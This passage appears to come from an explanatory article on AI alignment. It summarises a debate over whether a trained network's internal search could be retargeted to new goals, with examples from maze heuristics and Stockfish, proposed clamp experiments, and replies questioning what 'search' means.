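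Wentworth replied that good heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance between two points, which helps in reaching any destination. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its heuristics for judging positions and its endgame tables are specific to winning. A retargeted system might therefore be far less capable than one trained for the new goal.

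Shah and Wentworth came closer to agreeing about one possible design, in which a search calls itself to solve smaller problems. Researchers would retarget only the outermost search, which would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way but still expected most systems to rely more on skills specific to their training.

To inform this debate, clamp experiments could also measure how much performance drops when the goal is new but the environment is familiar. A small drop would suggest that the agent's skills serve many goals, as Wentworth expects, while a large drop would suggest that they are tied to the goals it practised.

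Two other replies concern the assumptions. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a network's concepts for the things people care about may exist but be very fuzzy, which would make them poor targets. *Searching for Search* observes that familiar algorithms give only a narrow picture of what search can be, and concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". The wall test has the same weakness, because it can distinguish a table from a textbook planner, but a trained network may do something that resembles neither.
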